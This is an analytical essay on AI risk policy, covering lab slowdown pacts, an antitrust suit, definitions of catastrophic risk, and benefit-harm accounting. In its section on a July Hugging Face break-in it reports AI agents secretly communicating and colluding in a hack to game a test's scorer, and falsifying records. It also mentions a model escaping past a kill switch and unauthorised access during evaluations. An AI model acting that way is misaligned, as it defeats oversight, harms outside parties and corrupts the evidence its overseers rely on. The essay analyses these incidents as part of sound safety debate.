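A company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a competitor. Two labs may both race even if they would both prefer that neither did, because a lab that slows alone loses customers and researchers to the other. Anthropic made this argument before September. Downes quotes its earlier view that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider public deliberation that was missing.

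The argument is good against a long halt but weak against short delays. OpenAI paused alone twice in three months and still had some of the strongest models. Parekh, citing Reuters, notes that Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading when it announced its waiting period and six-week delay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but investors apparently didn't see the delay as a disaster. The harm from a slowdown would grow with its length, and nobody knows at what point it would become unbearable.

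China makes the problem harder because a pact among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Condon reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in late September to share information on AI dangers and coordinate on safety, which is well short of an agreement on the speed of AI development.

### When rivals agree to slow down

The obvious solution is for the labs to slow down together, but that may be illegal. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may decide on its own to improve its products more slowly, but if rivals agree to do so, customers can argue that they conspired to sell worse products.

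Four consumers made that argument in a federal court in California on 18 September, six days after the essay. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, and want triple damages and an order to stop. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies the supposed victims as paying subscribers. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. It doesn't rely on leaked documents or allege that the executives' safety concerns are fake.

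Some of the plaintiffs' best evidence comes from Altman. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day, Lehane confirmed OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this sequence as proof that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. A court might instead find that the companies had only discussed safety and never agreed on a pace.

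A firmer commitment from Altman to slow down with the other labs would be more meaningful as a safety promise, but it would also look more like an unlawful agreement. The law may therefore explain some of what he left out on 12 September, but not why OpenAI has set no pace for itself. A company can adopt its own waiting period without anyone's permission, as Anthropic did. The lawsuit has not made Altman noticeably more careful. Ten weeks after it began, he and Brockman were asking the labs to agree on how capable their products should become.

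An exemption would also be risky, because companies allowed to discuss speed could go on to discuss prices or customers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse and propose their own way to structure safety talks in the meantime. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, explains that companies cannot request an exemption in Europe because Brussels abolished individual exemptions in 2004, and that its only informal safe harbour since then for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability.

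A law that required every large developer to slow down would remove most of the difficulty within the United States. No company would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying it, and the companies would be following a statute instead of a private agreement. Lehane's request for a pause mechanism in national law and the speed limits Amodei proposed in November are both moves toward such a law. The law would restrict developers heavily, but it would not conflict with the lighter restrictions Altman wants for people who use existing models. It would need the support of a president who has said he will not slow AI development.

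## Where tolerable harm ends and catastrophic risk begins

Altman advises the world to accept "bounded risks" and "risks that we understand" from AI but not "the really catastrophic risk", as Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him. His advice distinguishes these risks by how bad the harm could get and by whether people understand the risk well enough to predict it and repair the damage.

A risk can pass one test and fail the other. Epidemiologists understand quite well how smallpox would spread, but an outbreak could kill millions of people. An AI agent that deletes a stranger's holiday photos does very little harm, even if nobody can work out why it did so. If passing one test were enough, Altman's rule would accept the risk of a smallpox outbreak, so he presumably means that a risk has to pass both.

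The size test is harder to apply than it looks because it concerns the harm that could happen rather than the harm that did. A drunk driver who gets home safely has damaged nothing, but he still took a serious risk. To set an upper limit on the harm an AI system could do, people need either to understand the system or to confine it so well that its behaviour hardly matters. An agent on a computer with no network connection can ruin only that computer, so confinement can keep a poorly understood risk small for as long as it holds.

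### What the written definitions say

Altman gave Bordelon no numbers. The nearest ones are in a state law and in OpenAI's own policy.

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries and property damage. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the harm must arise from a single incident. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* lists the only kinds of incident that count: expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and other serious crimes, and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

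OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025 version) uses the term "severe harm" and sets a much higher bar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026) gives no general figure. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as one example. It is more specific about new chemical and biological weapons, where it is concerned with events at least as bad as COVID-19.

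| Source | Term | People | Money | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident of a listed kind |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage | None in the definition |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Catastrophic risk | No number | No number | "Existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems"; COVID-19 as the comparison for new weapons |
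| Altman, October 2026 | "The really catastrophic risk" | No number | No number | Includes "a serious loss of control to AI" |

OpenAI's threshold for the number of people harmed is at least 40 times California's, if "thousands" means at least 2,000. A cyberattack that killed 500 people and destroyed $20 billion of property could be a catastrophe under SB 53 without amounting to severe harm under OpenAI's policy.

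The table does not show how many deaths each author would accept. OpenAI writes that it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its safeguards also address many harms below it. SB 53's definition determines which risks a developer must plan for and report on, and other laws still apply to someone who kills 49 people. Altman, by contrast, uses his line to separate what the world should tolerate from what it should refuse, and none of these definitions was written for that purpose.

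The definitions also leave out a numerical probability. California requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material", which a court would have to interpret. Suppose one model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10,000 people at once, and another is certain to kill 10. The expected number of deaths is 10 in both cases, but only the first model could meet the California definition. The best argument for treating them differently, and for having a line like Altman's, is that a society can recover from ten deaths and change its rules, but may not get the chance after a large enough disaster.

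### The 10% remark

Altman came closer to naming a probability in a Fortune interview on 11 September, though Oreskovic and Sunil paraphrase his remark differently. Oreskovic (2026), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, writes that Altman considered a 10% risk of a catastrophic AI outcome "not acceptable" (Oreskovic's wording). Sunil writes that he rejected a 10% risk of AI killing people by the end of the decade, and insisted that OpenAI has not taken that risk and would not.

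"Killing people" could mean one person or everyone, but the background to the interview suggests it meant everyone. Shontell traces that week's alarm to a prediction by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had just resigned, that AI had a greater than 10% chance of killing all of humanity by 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded that his own estimate for the next decade was also above 10%.

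Altman rejected a 10% risk but did not say whether he would accept 5% or 1%. With about 8 billion people alive, a 1% chance of human extinction comes to 80 million expected deaths. If he meant literally that no gamble with humanity was acceptable, OpenAI could never train another frontier model, since nobody can show that the risk is zero. His limit is presumably between zero and 10%.

His assurance that OpenAI has stayed below 10% is also hard to check. In July he would not put a number on the risk of extinction, though he thought AI probably wouldn't kill everyone, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). Someone can be confident that a risk is below 10% without having an exact figure, but outsiders would need to see the reasoning. Shontell puts Musk's estimate at 10% to 20% and Amodei's at 10% to 25%, but those figures are for AI as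 a whole, not OpenAI's share of the risk.

That difference matters because the world's total risk can exceed the limit each company sets for itself. Suppose six companies each run an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes one is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 11%, even though each company could truthfully say that it would never take a 10% risk.

Anthropic gives a similar reason for loosening its own policy. It used to promise to reduce the risks from its models to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It now commits to the measures it expects to manage alone and recommends stricter ones for the whole industry, because it says the least careful developers would otherwise set the pace of AI development. It is also supposed to explain in its risk reports whether a model's benefits justify its risks. This complicates the contrast Altman drew with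 Anthropic, because Anthropic's policy allows catastrophic risks to be weighed against benefits, while Altman says the world should simply refuse such risks.

OpenAI's written policy is more flexible than Altman's words. Fortune (2025) reported in April that the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk", its highest category, if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk". Withholding a second dangerous model achieves less once the first is available, but the exception weakens the limit during a race, when people would most want to rely on it.

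### Scams, ransomware and weapons

An ordinary scam passes both of Altman's tests. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write a letter that cheats a pensioner out of $1,500, the loss is limited, and the police and banks know how such frauds work. But a million such frauds would cost $1.5 billion, which is more than California's figure, and the law would not count them together because they are separate incidents. Small harms can add up to more harm than a disaster that everyone agrees is unacceptable. Altman could reply that a million separate frauds give society a million chances to notice and respond. That is true, and it is probably why he thinks of scams as bounded.

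Hospital ransomware is a harder case for him. Ransomware locks an organisation's files until it pays. An attack on one hospital could delay treatment and perhaps kill a few patients, but hospitals can prepare by keeping backups and practising working on paper. But if a criminal used AI to attack 300 hospitals on the same night, those preparations might fail everywhere at once, because ambulances could not take patients to the next hospital. Both attacks would use the same familiar method and differ only in scale, but AI makes the larger attack easier to carry out.

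Altman did not say how large a hack he would tolerate, and SB 53 doesn't settle the question either. The law covers cyberattacks by a model without "meaningful human oversight", according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If a gang closely directed the model throughout, the attack might fall outside the definition no matter how many patients died.

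Helping someone make a biological weapon falls on the catastrophic side of any plausible line. A weapon that spreads from person to person has no natural limit on the harm it can do, and knowing how it works would not make it tolerable. The first threshold in Anthropic's policy is whether a model could significantly help people with only basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. A more demanding threshold is whether a model could replace an expert whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit from a pool of a few hundred or so.

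This case supports Altman's position, because a company can refuse to help with weapons and still serve everyone else. Anthropic says the models it sells to the public have filters that block dangerous requests, with exemptions for trusted users. A developer can therefore tolerate some scams and still restrict biology requests much more strictly in the same product. Some legitimate researchers will lose access to answers they need, or have to apply for it, but that is a much smaller restriction than letting only one lab have AI.

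### What happened at Hugging Face

In these three cases a person chooses the harm, but nobody chose the harm in July's break-in at Hugging Face. Outsiders could study the break-in because OpenAI gave them access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) bases its findings on six days of work at OpenAI and on internal records. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They took no payment from OpenAI. The company could redact confidential information, but the three say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they noted.

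On 8 July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. The agents ran on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unusually persistent internal model. OpenAI had accidentally given some agents impossible tasks, and many agents, usually those ones, looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and by 13 July they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack that gained access to Hugging Face's servers. They were looking more for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked than for the answers.

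The direct harm seems to have been limited. Quiroz-Gutierrez and Sunil mention no deaths or injuries from the break-in, and neither estimates the cost of the damage. OpenAI also lost two weeks of training. Nothing in these accounts suggests a loss near California's $1 billion, let alone OpenAI's hundreds of billions.

But the way the attack spread makes it hard to call the risk bounded. If 10,000 agents each had an independent 1% chance of joining an attack, about 100 would join and the number would almost never exceed 150, so a company could plan for it. The agents at Hugging Face did not act independently. Only a small share of the agents OpenAI started ever found the message board, but of the 533 active on it as the attack gathered pace, more than 90% quickly joined in. A low average rate of misbehaviour is not very reassuring if one agent's discovery can lead hundreds of others to join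 an attack.

The agents also worked too fast for infrequent supervision. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation*, reports that they had developed a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. A company that reviewed its logs once a day could have missed that entire stage.

It is harder to say how well people understand the incident. Wijk and colleagues established a motive, and the impossible tasks are a mistake that a company can correct. In the transcripts they saw, agents that reasoned about tampering with their records wanted to fool the automatic scorer rather than people, which is less worrying than a plan to deceive OpenAI's staff. But about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated contained small-scale falsifications, so the agents had damaged some of the evidence that investigators needed. Agents also recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was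 unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Some even risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. Correcting the impossible tasks would remove one occasion for this behaviour, but it would not explain why agents were willing to cooperate in it.

The investigation did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, so its findings do not show whether the same motive was behind them.

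### The Australian data and Anthropic's four incidents

Sunil reports that OpenAI's agents also accessed Australian government data. Quiroz-Gutierrez calls it a hack, but neither reporter describes what the agents saw or what the consequences were. Without those details, nobody can say how large the harm was. Government data includes both lists of public holidays and medical records, and a government cannot reverse the disclosure of private information once someone has seen it.

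Anthropic disclosed in September that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives no figure for the damage here either. As in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a developer was testing hacking ability and a model reached computers outside the test. The similarity makes it harder to blame the July break-in on a culture specific to OpenAI.

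Such incidents seem to be common across the industry. METR had already documented dozens more at all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A count like that mixes trivial failures with serious ones, so it is evidence that the problem is widespread, not that it is severe.

### Small harms and early losses of control

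At Hugging Face, the agents clearly acted against OpenAI's wishes, but it is less certain that OpenAI had lost the ability to stop them. Wijk and colleagues say the attack declined because many agents' runs ended, including those of its main coordinators, and because it failed to produce useful information about the scorer. Their account doesn't include a failed attempt by OpenAI to shut the agents down. OpenAI may have been able to stop them all along without knowing that it needed to.

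Still, an off switch only helps if someone knows when to use it. For several days, hundreds of agents did something that OpenAI had not authorised and would have forbidden, which can fairly be called a brief loss of control that caused limited harm. The escape on 20 September, when OpenAI's kill switch reportedly failed, is a clearer example of loss of control, even if that model did less damage. The Australian and Anthropic cases also involved unauthorised actions, but Sunil and Quiroz-Gutierrez describe them too briefly to show how quickly anyone could have stopped them.

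So the agent cases can be both bounded harms and early losses of control, and whether the world should tolerate them depends on what Altman means by "serious". All of them could be tolerable if he measures seriousness by damage, but at least the July and September incidents look much worse if he measures it by how long a system escapes correction. The second measure is better because the harm in July was limited partly by what the agents happened to be looking for, which was information about a test. Agents with the same access and a more destructive aim could have done far more damage.

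Altman's public comments suggest that he would not dismiss these cases as an acceptable result of progress. According to Fortune, he described the July break-in as OpenAI's biggest single wake-up call and said that companies should report and investigate serious accidents more openly. But he was wary of reading too much into the break-in, telling Axios that he would not treat it as "one incident that people can project all sorts of things onto" and pointing instead to the models' rapid progress.

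### The case for a shared cause

Small harms and catastrophes from AI may come from the same source, although Altman's remark assumes that a society can accept the small harms and refuse the catastrophes. If training rewards a model for passing tests by whatever means work, the model may learn to get around obstacles, including people and safeguards. A weak model with that tendency cheats on an exercise, but a much stronger one might disable the systems that would let people correct it. Amodei's fear of a botnet that takes over the internet, which he based on the July break-in, depends on roughly this argument.

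Small failures would then be evidence about large ones. As an invented example, suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a company's models have a dangerous underlying fault, which would produce small break-ins 90% of the time. Without the fault, break-ins would occur 30% of the time. After a break-in, the probability of the fault rises to 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.24), or about 43%. If the chance of catastrophe is 5% with the fault and 0.1% without it, the overall risk of catastrophe roughly doubles, from 1.1% to 2.2%. A break-in that does almost no damage can therefore still be alarming.

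In this example the break-in reveals a danger that was already there, rather than causing the later catastrophe. Tolerating the break-in makes matters worse only if the company leaves the fault in place, or gets so used to small failures that it stops looking for faults. NASA did something like this before 1986, when a booster rocket seal failed and the space shuttle Challenger was lost with all seven people aboard. Engineers had found damage to the seals on earlier flights, but because the shuttles kept coming back, managers came to regard the damage as an acceptable risk.

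The objection is much weaker for ordinary misuse. Scammers and terrorists may both exploit poor safeguards, but a company can put stronger filters on biology than on business letters. If it does, it can tolerate some fraud without necessarily making a weapon more likely. The exception is a trick that defeats all of a model's safeguards. If a company ignored the trick because criminals had used it only for scams, others could still use it to develop weapons.

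### Learning from limited failures

Altman's side can reasonably reply that people improve safeguards by learning from limited failures. Engineers rarely foresee every way a complicated system can go wrong. Airlines became safer partly because investigators studied crashes and near misses. Similarly, a company that had never seen its agents cooperate in a hack might not have prepared for one. In the invented example, a company that used the break-in to find and remove the fault would reduce the risk of catastrophe to 0.1%, lower than anyone had thought before the break-in.

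Altman made a version of this argument to Fortune in September. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that "society needs to contend with these models at each level of capability". He had also discussed pausing at new levels to allow more progress on safety. Besides apologising, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards after July, admitted investigators and asked California for tougher rules.

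But a company has to find and fix the cause before its next, more capable model arrives. OpenAI announced new security protocols in August, and another model escaped in September. The protocols may have prevented other escapes, or the September one may have had a different cause, but one round of learning was not enough. Altman seemed to accept this on 11 September, when he told Oreskovic's colleague Shontell that OpenAI could not push much further on capabilities without more progress on monitoring and alignment.

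There is also a limit to what people can learn from small failures. A model that behaves badly in tests where cheating is useful may behave differently when it has real power. People could fix every failure they had seen and still know little about the one that mattered most. Aviation is an imperfect comparison because this year's aircraft usually resemble last year's, and the industry can recover from a crash investigators did not predict.

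### What would decide between them

The causes of the incidents would be the most direct evidence. METR wants companies to log cases of agent misbehaviour systematically, investigate the worst ones, and ask what "motives" produced them and how those arose in training and use. The Decoder reports that METR would ideally have independent researchers do this work or at least review it. If investigators at several companies kept finding the same trained tendency behind different incidents, the shared-cause objection would become much stronger, whereas finding mostly unrelated mistakes, such as an impossible task or a badly configured network, would do the same for Altman's reply.

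Researchers could also test whether small and large failures are connected. They could train one version of a model to stop cheating on ordinary tests, leave another version alone, and compare how often each attempts dangerous actions in a secure simulation. If the trained version attempted fewer, the small and large failures would probably share a cause. If it stopped cheating but attempted just as many, either the failures have separate causes or the model has only learned to avoid cheating in situations that look like the tests. Researchers would need to rule out the second explanation before concluding that the causes are separate.

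Companies could also publish how often such failures happen and how quickly they catch them. The number of incidents alone would be misleading. If break-ins went from four in a million test runs to eight in 10 million, the count would double but the rate would fall by 80%. Severity matters too, because failures could become rarer but involve more agents or last longer. If stronger models failed less often and staff stopped the failures within minutes instead of days, that would be good evidence that companies were learning.

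For AI agents, the evidence so far slightly favours the objection that accepting small harms brings very large ones closer. Similar failures have appeared at several companies, and OpenAI had another escape soon after it tightened its controls. The evidence about catastrophe is still thin. There is much less reason to think the objection holds for scams and most other misuse by people. Altman's rule would be more convincing if he made this distinction and treated an agent's unauthorised break-in as a risk that people do not yet understand, even when it does very little damage.

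## Whether the good uses outweigh the bad

Altman's case for tolerating misuse relies on his forecast, quoted by Wheatley, that people will do "orders of magnitude" more good than bad with AI. He could mean that good uses will outnumber bad ones, that AI's total benefit will exceed its total harm, or that every affected group will benefit overall. "Orders of magnitude" means a ratio of at least 100 to 1. Good uses may well outnumber bad ones by that much. The evidence for a ratio that high in total benefit to harm is weaker, and some groups will almost certainly be worse off.

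### Counting the uses

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a paper by OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard, classified messages by topic and found that practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations. The study drew on 1.5 million conversations at a time when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*. By August 2026 more than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT, and the same three uses were still the most common, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026).

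A message on a harmless-sounding topic can still have a harmful purpose. A bank clerk and a fraudster may both ask for a polite letter about a suspended account, and both requests count as writing. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, also sorts messages by whether the user is asking for information, requesting a task or expressing a feeling, but those labels don't separate honest users from dishonest ones either. The data also leave out business accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, which a hacker might well prefer to an ordinary chat.

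The mix of uses also varies with the sample. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) uses WildChat, a collection of chats that people let researchers record in return for free access. Self-expression made up about 41% of the Australians' non-work conversations, compared with 11% in OpenAI's worldwide data.

*ShareChat* (2025) comes closer to counting bad behaviour. It used software to detect toxic language in 104,107 conversations from five chatbot services, and found that users had written something toxic in 6.8% to 9.7% of them, depending on the detection method. If every toxic conversation were a bad use and every other one a good use, good uses would outnumber bad ones by only about 9 to 1 or 14 to 1. But the software detects insults, threats and obscenity, so it would flag someone who swears at a chatbot and miss a polite phishing email. Users had also chosen to share these conversations,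 and few criminals would share theirs.

For good uses to outnumber bad ones 100 to 1, at most about 1% of uses can be bad. That seems likely, since most people are not criminals and most of what they ask for is mundane, but nobody has measured it. Even if only one in 10,000 of a billion users were a criminal, that would be 100,000 people, each of whom could use a single conversation to write a message that reaches thousands of victims.

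### Adding up benefit and harm

The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average answer was $98. In their Wall Street Journal article *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025), they multiplied this by 12 months and about 82 million users to estimate a benefit of roughly $97 billion in 2024, most of which would not appear in GDP.

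On the other side, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center counted about 22,000 complaints involving AI in its annual report for 2025, with losses of about $893 million. The estimated benefits are about 109 times those losses, just enough to justify Altman's phrase.

That result is unreliable because the figures come from different years and the FBI counts only losses that victims report and connect with AI. Victims who never learn that AI wrote the message or cloned the voice won't mention it. If the FBI counted only a tenth of the true losses, the ratio of benefit to losses would fall to about 11 to 1. The FBI's figure could also overstate the harm from AI, because some of those frauds would have succeeded without it. As a rough check, if AI were blamed for all the internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025, which cost nearly $21 billion, the benefit would still be between four and five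 times as large, though that is well short of orders of magnitude.

The $97 billion includes the value that scammers and cheating students place on chatbots. People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, 16 experienced software developers thought AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown is out of date, but the trial is still a good reason to be wary of benefits that users estimate for themselves.

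Studies of output avoid that problem. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents as their company introduced an AI assistant. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. This is good evidence of a benefit, but it comes from one company and one kind of job, and it doesn't show who received the gain.

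Cyberattacks are harder to value in money than fraud or customer support. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. It did not estimate the damage in money, and it is hard to see how it could have, because stolen secrets have no market price and the victims may not know what the thieves will do with them. Developers can also report only the misuse they detect on their own systems, so their reports leave out people who download a model and run it on a private computer.

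The total benefit so far probably exceeds the recorded harm, perhaps by a factor of ten or more. The factor could be a hundred, depending on which losses one counts. None of these figures includes possible future disasters or the harm to people whose mental health gets worse after long conversations with a chatbot.

### Who gains and who loses

Even if the good uses of AI outweigh the bad overall, that is no comfort to the people harmed. The victim of a voice-cloning scam, for example, may have no use for AI at all.

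TechSpot lists harms that people can suffer without using a chatbot, including lost jobs, noise and pollution from data centres, and copyright infringement. The article gives no figures for these harms. It is also too dismissive of the benefits, which it describes as mostly limited to science and often small. A billion people presumably get something from ChatGPT, even if it is only help with writing emails. But the list is useful because studies of users leave out everyone else by design.

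AI may help some workers and hurt others. In the customer-support study, the least experienced agents improved most, while the best ones gained little speed and their quality slipped slightly. Outside that company, beginners may be doing worse. The August version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used US payroll records to estimate that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to less exposed work. Other causes, such as higher interest rates, may explain part of the drop. Both findings can be true, because an assistant can make junior employees more productive and also lead a company to hire fewer of them.

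The gains among users are uneven as well. Chatterji and colleagues found that educated people in highly paid professions were more likely to use ChatGPT for work. A later paper with the same main title, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), looked at India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. In India, 18.5% of conversations were about work, compared with 27% in the earlier worldwide study. Indians may still benefit as much, since help with a medical question may be worth more than help with a spreadsheet.

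The common work tasks in those four countries included writing CVs, applying for jobs and preparing for interviews. Each applicant who uses ChatGPT for this may gain, but if 100 people improve their applications for one job, there is still only one job. Some of what users count as a benefit comes at the expense of other applicants, so adding up what each user says in a survey the tool is worth to them would overstate the total benefit.

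If Altman meant that every group will gain more than it loses, he is wrong. Almost no major technology would meet that standard, so this is not a reason to ban AI. But because some groups will lose more than they gain, it is worth asking whether the winners will compensate them, which a forecast of total gains and losses doesn't show.

### A worked example with a rare disaster

As a made-up example, suppose people use an AI system a million times for good purposes and a thousand times for bad ones. Each good use is worth $10, and each bad use costs someone $1,000. Good uses outnumber bad ones by 1,000 to 1, but their total benefit is only 10 times the total harm, because one bad use does as much harm as 100 good uses do good.

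If the same system also has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the expected cost of that risk is the probability multiplied by the loss, or $100 million.

| Item | Number or probability | Value of each | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good uses | 1,000,000 | +$10 | +$10 million |
| Bad uses | 1,000 | −$1,000 | −$1 million |
| Disaster | 1 in 10,000 | −$1 trillion | −$100 million |
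| Total without the disaster | | | +$9 million |
| Total with the disaster | | | −$91 million |

The chance of disaster turns a comfortable gain into a large expected loss, even though good uses are as common as before. The risk would also be very hard to detect. If the world ran this system 100 times with the same chance of disaster each time, there would be a 99% chance that no disaster would occur, and the record would then show only 100 gains of $9 million. Usage studies and fraud statistics can miss such a risk in the same way, so even perfect ones could not establish the overall expected gain or loss.

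Altman could reply that he never offered to accept such a loss. He excludes catastrophic risks from the bargain, so he would remove the disaster from the table and keep the $9 million. That fairly describes what he would agree to, but refusing a risk does not remove it. Somebody has to reduce the disaster's probability, which in this example must fall by 91%, to about 9 in a million, for the system to break even. For benefits to outweigh harms by 5 to 1, it must fall by 99%.

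Altman does not seem to think anyone has finished this work. In an interview, he told Vanity Fair that the chance of AI ending human civilisation was not zero, according to Zhao Ying's article *Altman深度访谈* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. His claim about good and bad uses therefore depends on whether companies can recognise and prevent catastrophic risks while keeping most of the benefits.

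The surest way to avoid a dangerous model's risks is not to build it, but that also means giving up its benefits. If only a much more powerful model could cure most diseases, and that model might also escape control, Altman can't count the cures while leaving out the risk. He could count them if researchers found a way to make the model safe, or if a weaker model could produce the same cures.

Harms between a $1,000 scam and a $1 trillion disaster can also outweigh the benefits. If the example had a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $10 billion cyberattack instead of the disaster, the expected cost would be $10 million, enough to turn the $9 million gain into a $1 million loss. Altman has explicitly accepted some harms of this intermediate kind.

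### Open models, attackers and defenders

Altman supports open models, although he told Vanity Fair to expect a wave of cybersecurity problems from them. According to Zhao, he thinks society will have to accept fairly serious cybersecurity incidents in return for the freedom that open models bring. Vanity Fair published the interview on 5 October, but *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) dates the first of its two sessions to 11 September. Altman may therefore have described this trade-off before he described a similar one to Bordelon, which drew much criticism.

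Altman had already warned in April that AI could lead to a "world-shaking" cyberattack within the year, and he mentioned open-source models as a danger (Gülen, 2026, *Sam Altman warns of imminent “world-shaking” cyberattack risk*). Such an attack may not be a bounded risk.

A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them or attackers exploit them. The outcome depends largely on who gets the model first and how quickly repairs reach the computers that need them. Anthropic gave defenders a head start by restricting access to Mythos at first. SiliconANGLE reports that Amodei feared Mythos, in the wrong hands, could greatly damage finance, critical infrastructure and national security, and that Anthropic refused to endorse open-weight models.

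An open model of equal ability ends the head start permanently. Its developer cannot withdraw it, watch for misuse or stop people from removing its safeguards. Suppose, again with invented figures, that open models catch up eight months after defenders first get a new ability. A bank that repairs its systems in three months finishes five months early, but a hospital that needs a year to replace the software in its scanners is exposed for four months. If open models caught up in two months, the bank would be exposed for one month and the hospital for ten. Attackers can target the slowest defenders, who could be in serious trouble even while the average defender is doing well.

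Altman compared the acceptable level of risk to aviation, where planes still crash despite very strict regulation. The comparison partly supports him, since people keep flying. But regulators can ground every aircraft of a type after a design fault causes a crash, while nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Learning from mistakes is therefore much riskier with an open release.

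The long run may favour defenders. A flaw in widely used software needs only one repair, which everyone can then install, and AI could check new programs before anyone relies on them. Open models would help, especially for small organisations that cannot afford the best commercial models or would rather not send their code to another company. The dangerous period is before old software has been repaired. Epoch AI's review of Mythos is slightly discouraging because it found a clearer improvement in exploiting flaws than in finding them. Better exploitation helps attackers use known flaws before software owners install the repairs, whereas defenders mostly need help finding and fixing flaws.

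Unlike a software flaw, fraud can't be fixed with a patch. Banks can delay suspicious payments and phone companies can block some calls, but a person who learns to distrust one kind of message can still be fooled by another. Neither fraudsters nor the people trying to stop them are likely to win permanently, so the annual cost of AI-assisted fraud could rise and fall for years.

Altman thinks the balance has already shifted. By Zhao's account, he told Vanity Fair that a year earlier a company could reasonably release a slightly unsafe model and expect nothing very bad to happen, but that this was no longer true. OpenAI had held back its Astra 6.1 model because it did not meet the company's safety standards. If he is right, the mostly favourable figures from 2024 and 2025 describe models too weak to do the worst harm, and are a poor guide to the next generation, which he warned Axios about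 in September. His forecast may still come true for those models, but only if safeguards and defences improve along with them.

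## Who may accept a risk on everyone's behalf

Even if AI's benefits far exceed its harms, someone has to have the right to accept those harms for the people who suffer them. DeSantis's complaint that nobody elected Altman is a popular version of an argument about consent:

1. Many victims of AI-enabled fraud or hacking do not use AI, so they cannot have agreed to the risk by signing up for it.
2. Anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk needs their agreement or a legitimate public decision, such as a law.
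3. A company's judgement that the benefits are worth the risk is neither of these.

By this argument, OpenAI is not entitled to accept the risk for outsiders, even if it judges the benefits correctly. After the July break-in, for example, Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five of its customers' datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Those customers had never agreed to take part in a test of OpenAI's models.

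The second step applies only to serious risks. Someone who lights a barbecue puts the neighbours at a tiny risk and does not need a law to authorise it. The argument therefore needs some idea of how much risk is too much, as well as who may decide.

### Replies to the consent argument

Altman's defenders can point out that every widespread technology endangers people who did not choose it. Cars kill pedestrians, and power stations pollute the air of people who live nearby. But legislatures set the terms on which people may drive. The comparison shows that public authorities may accept a risk for everyone, but it does little to justify a company doing so itself.

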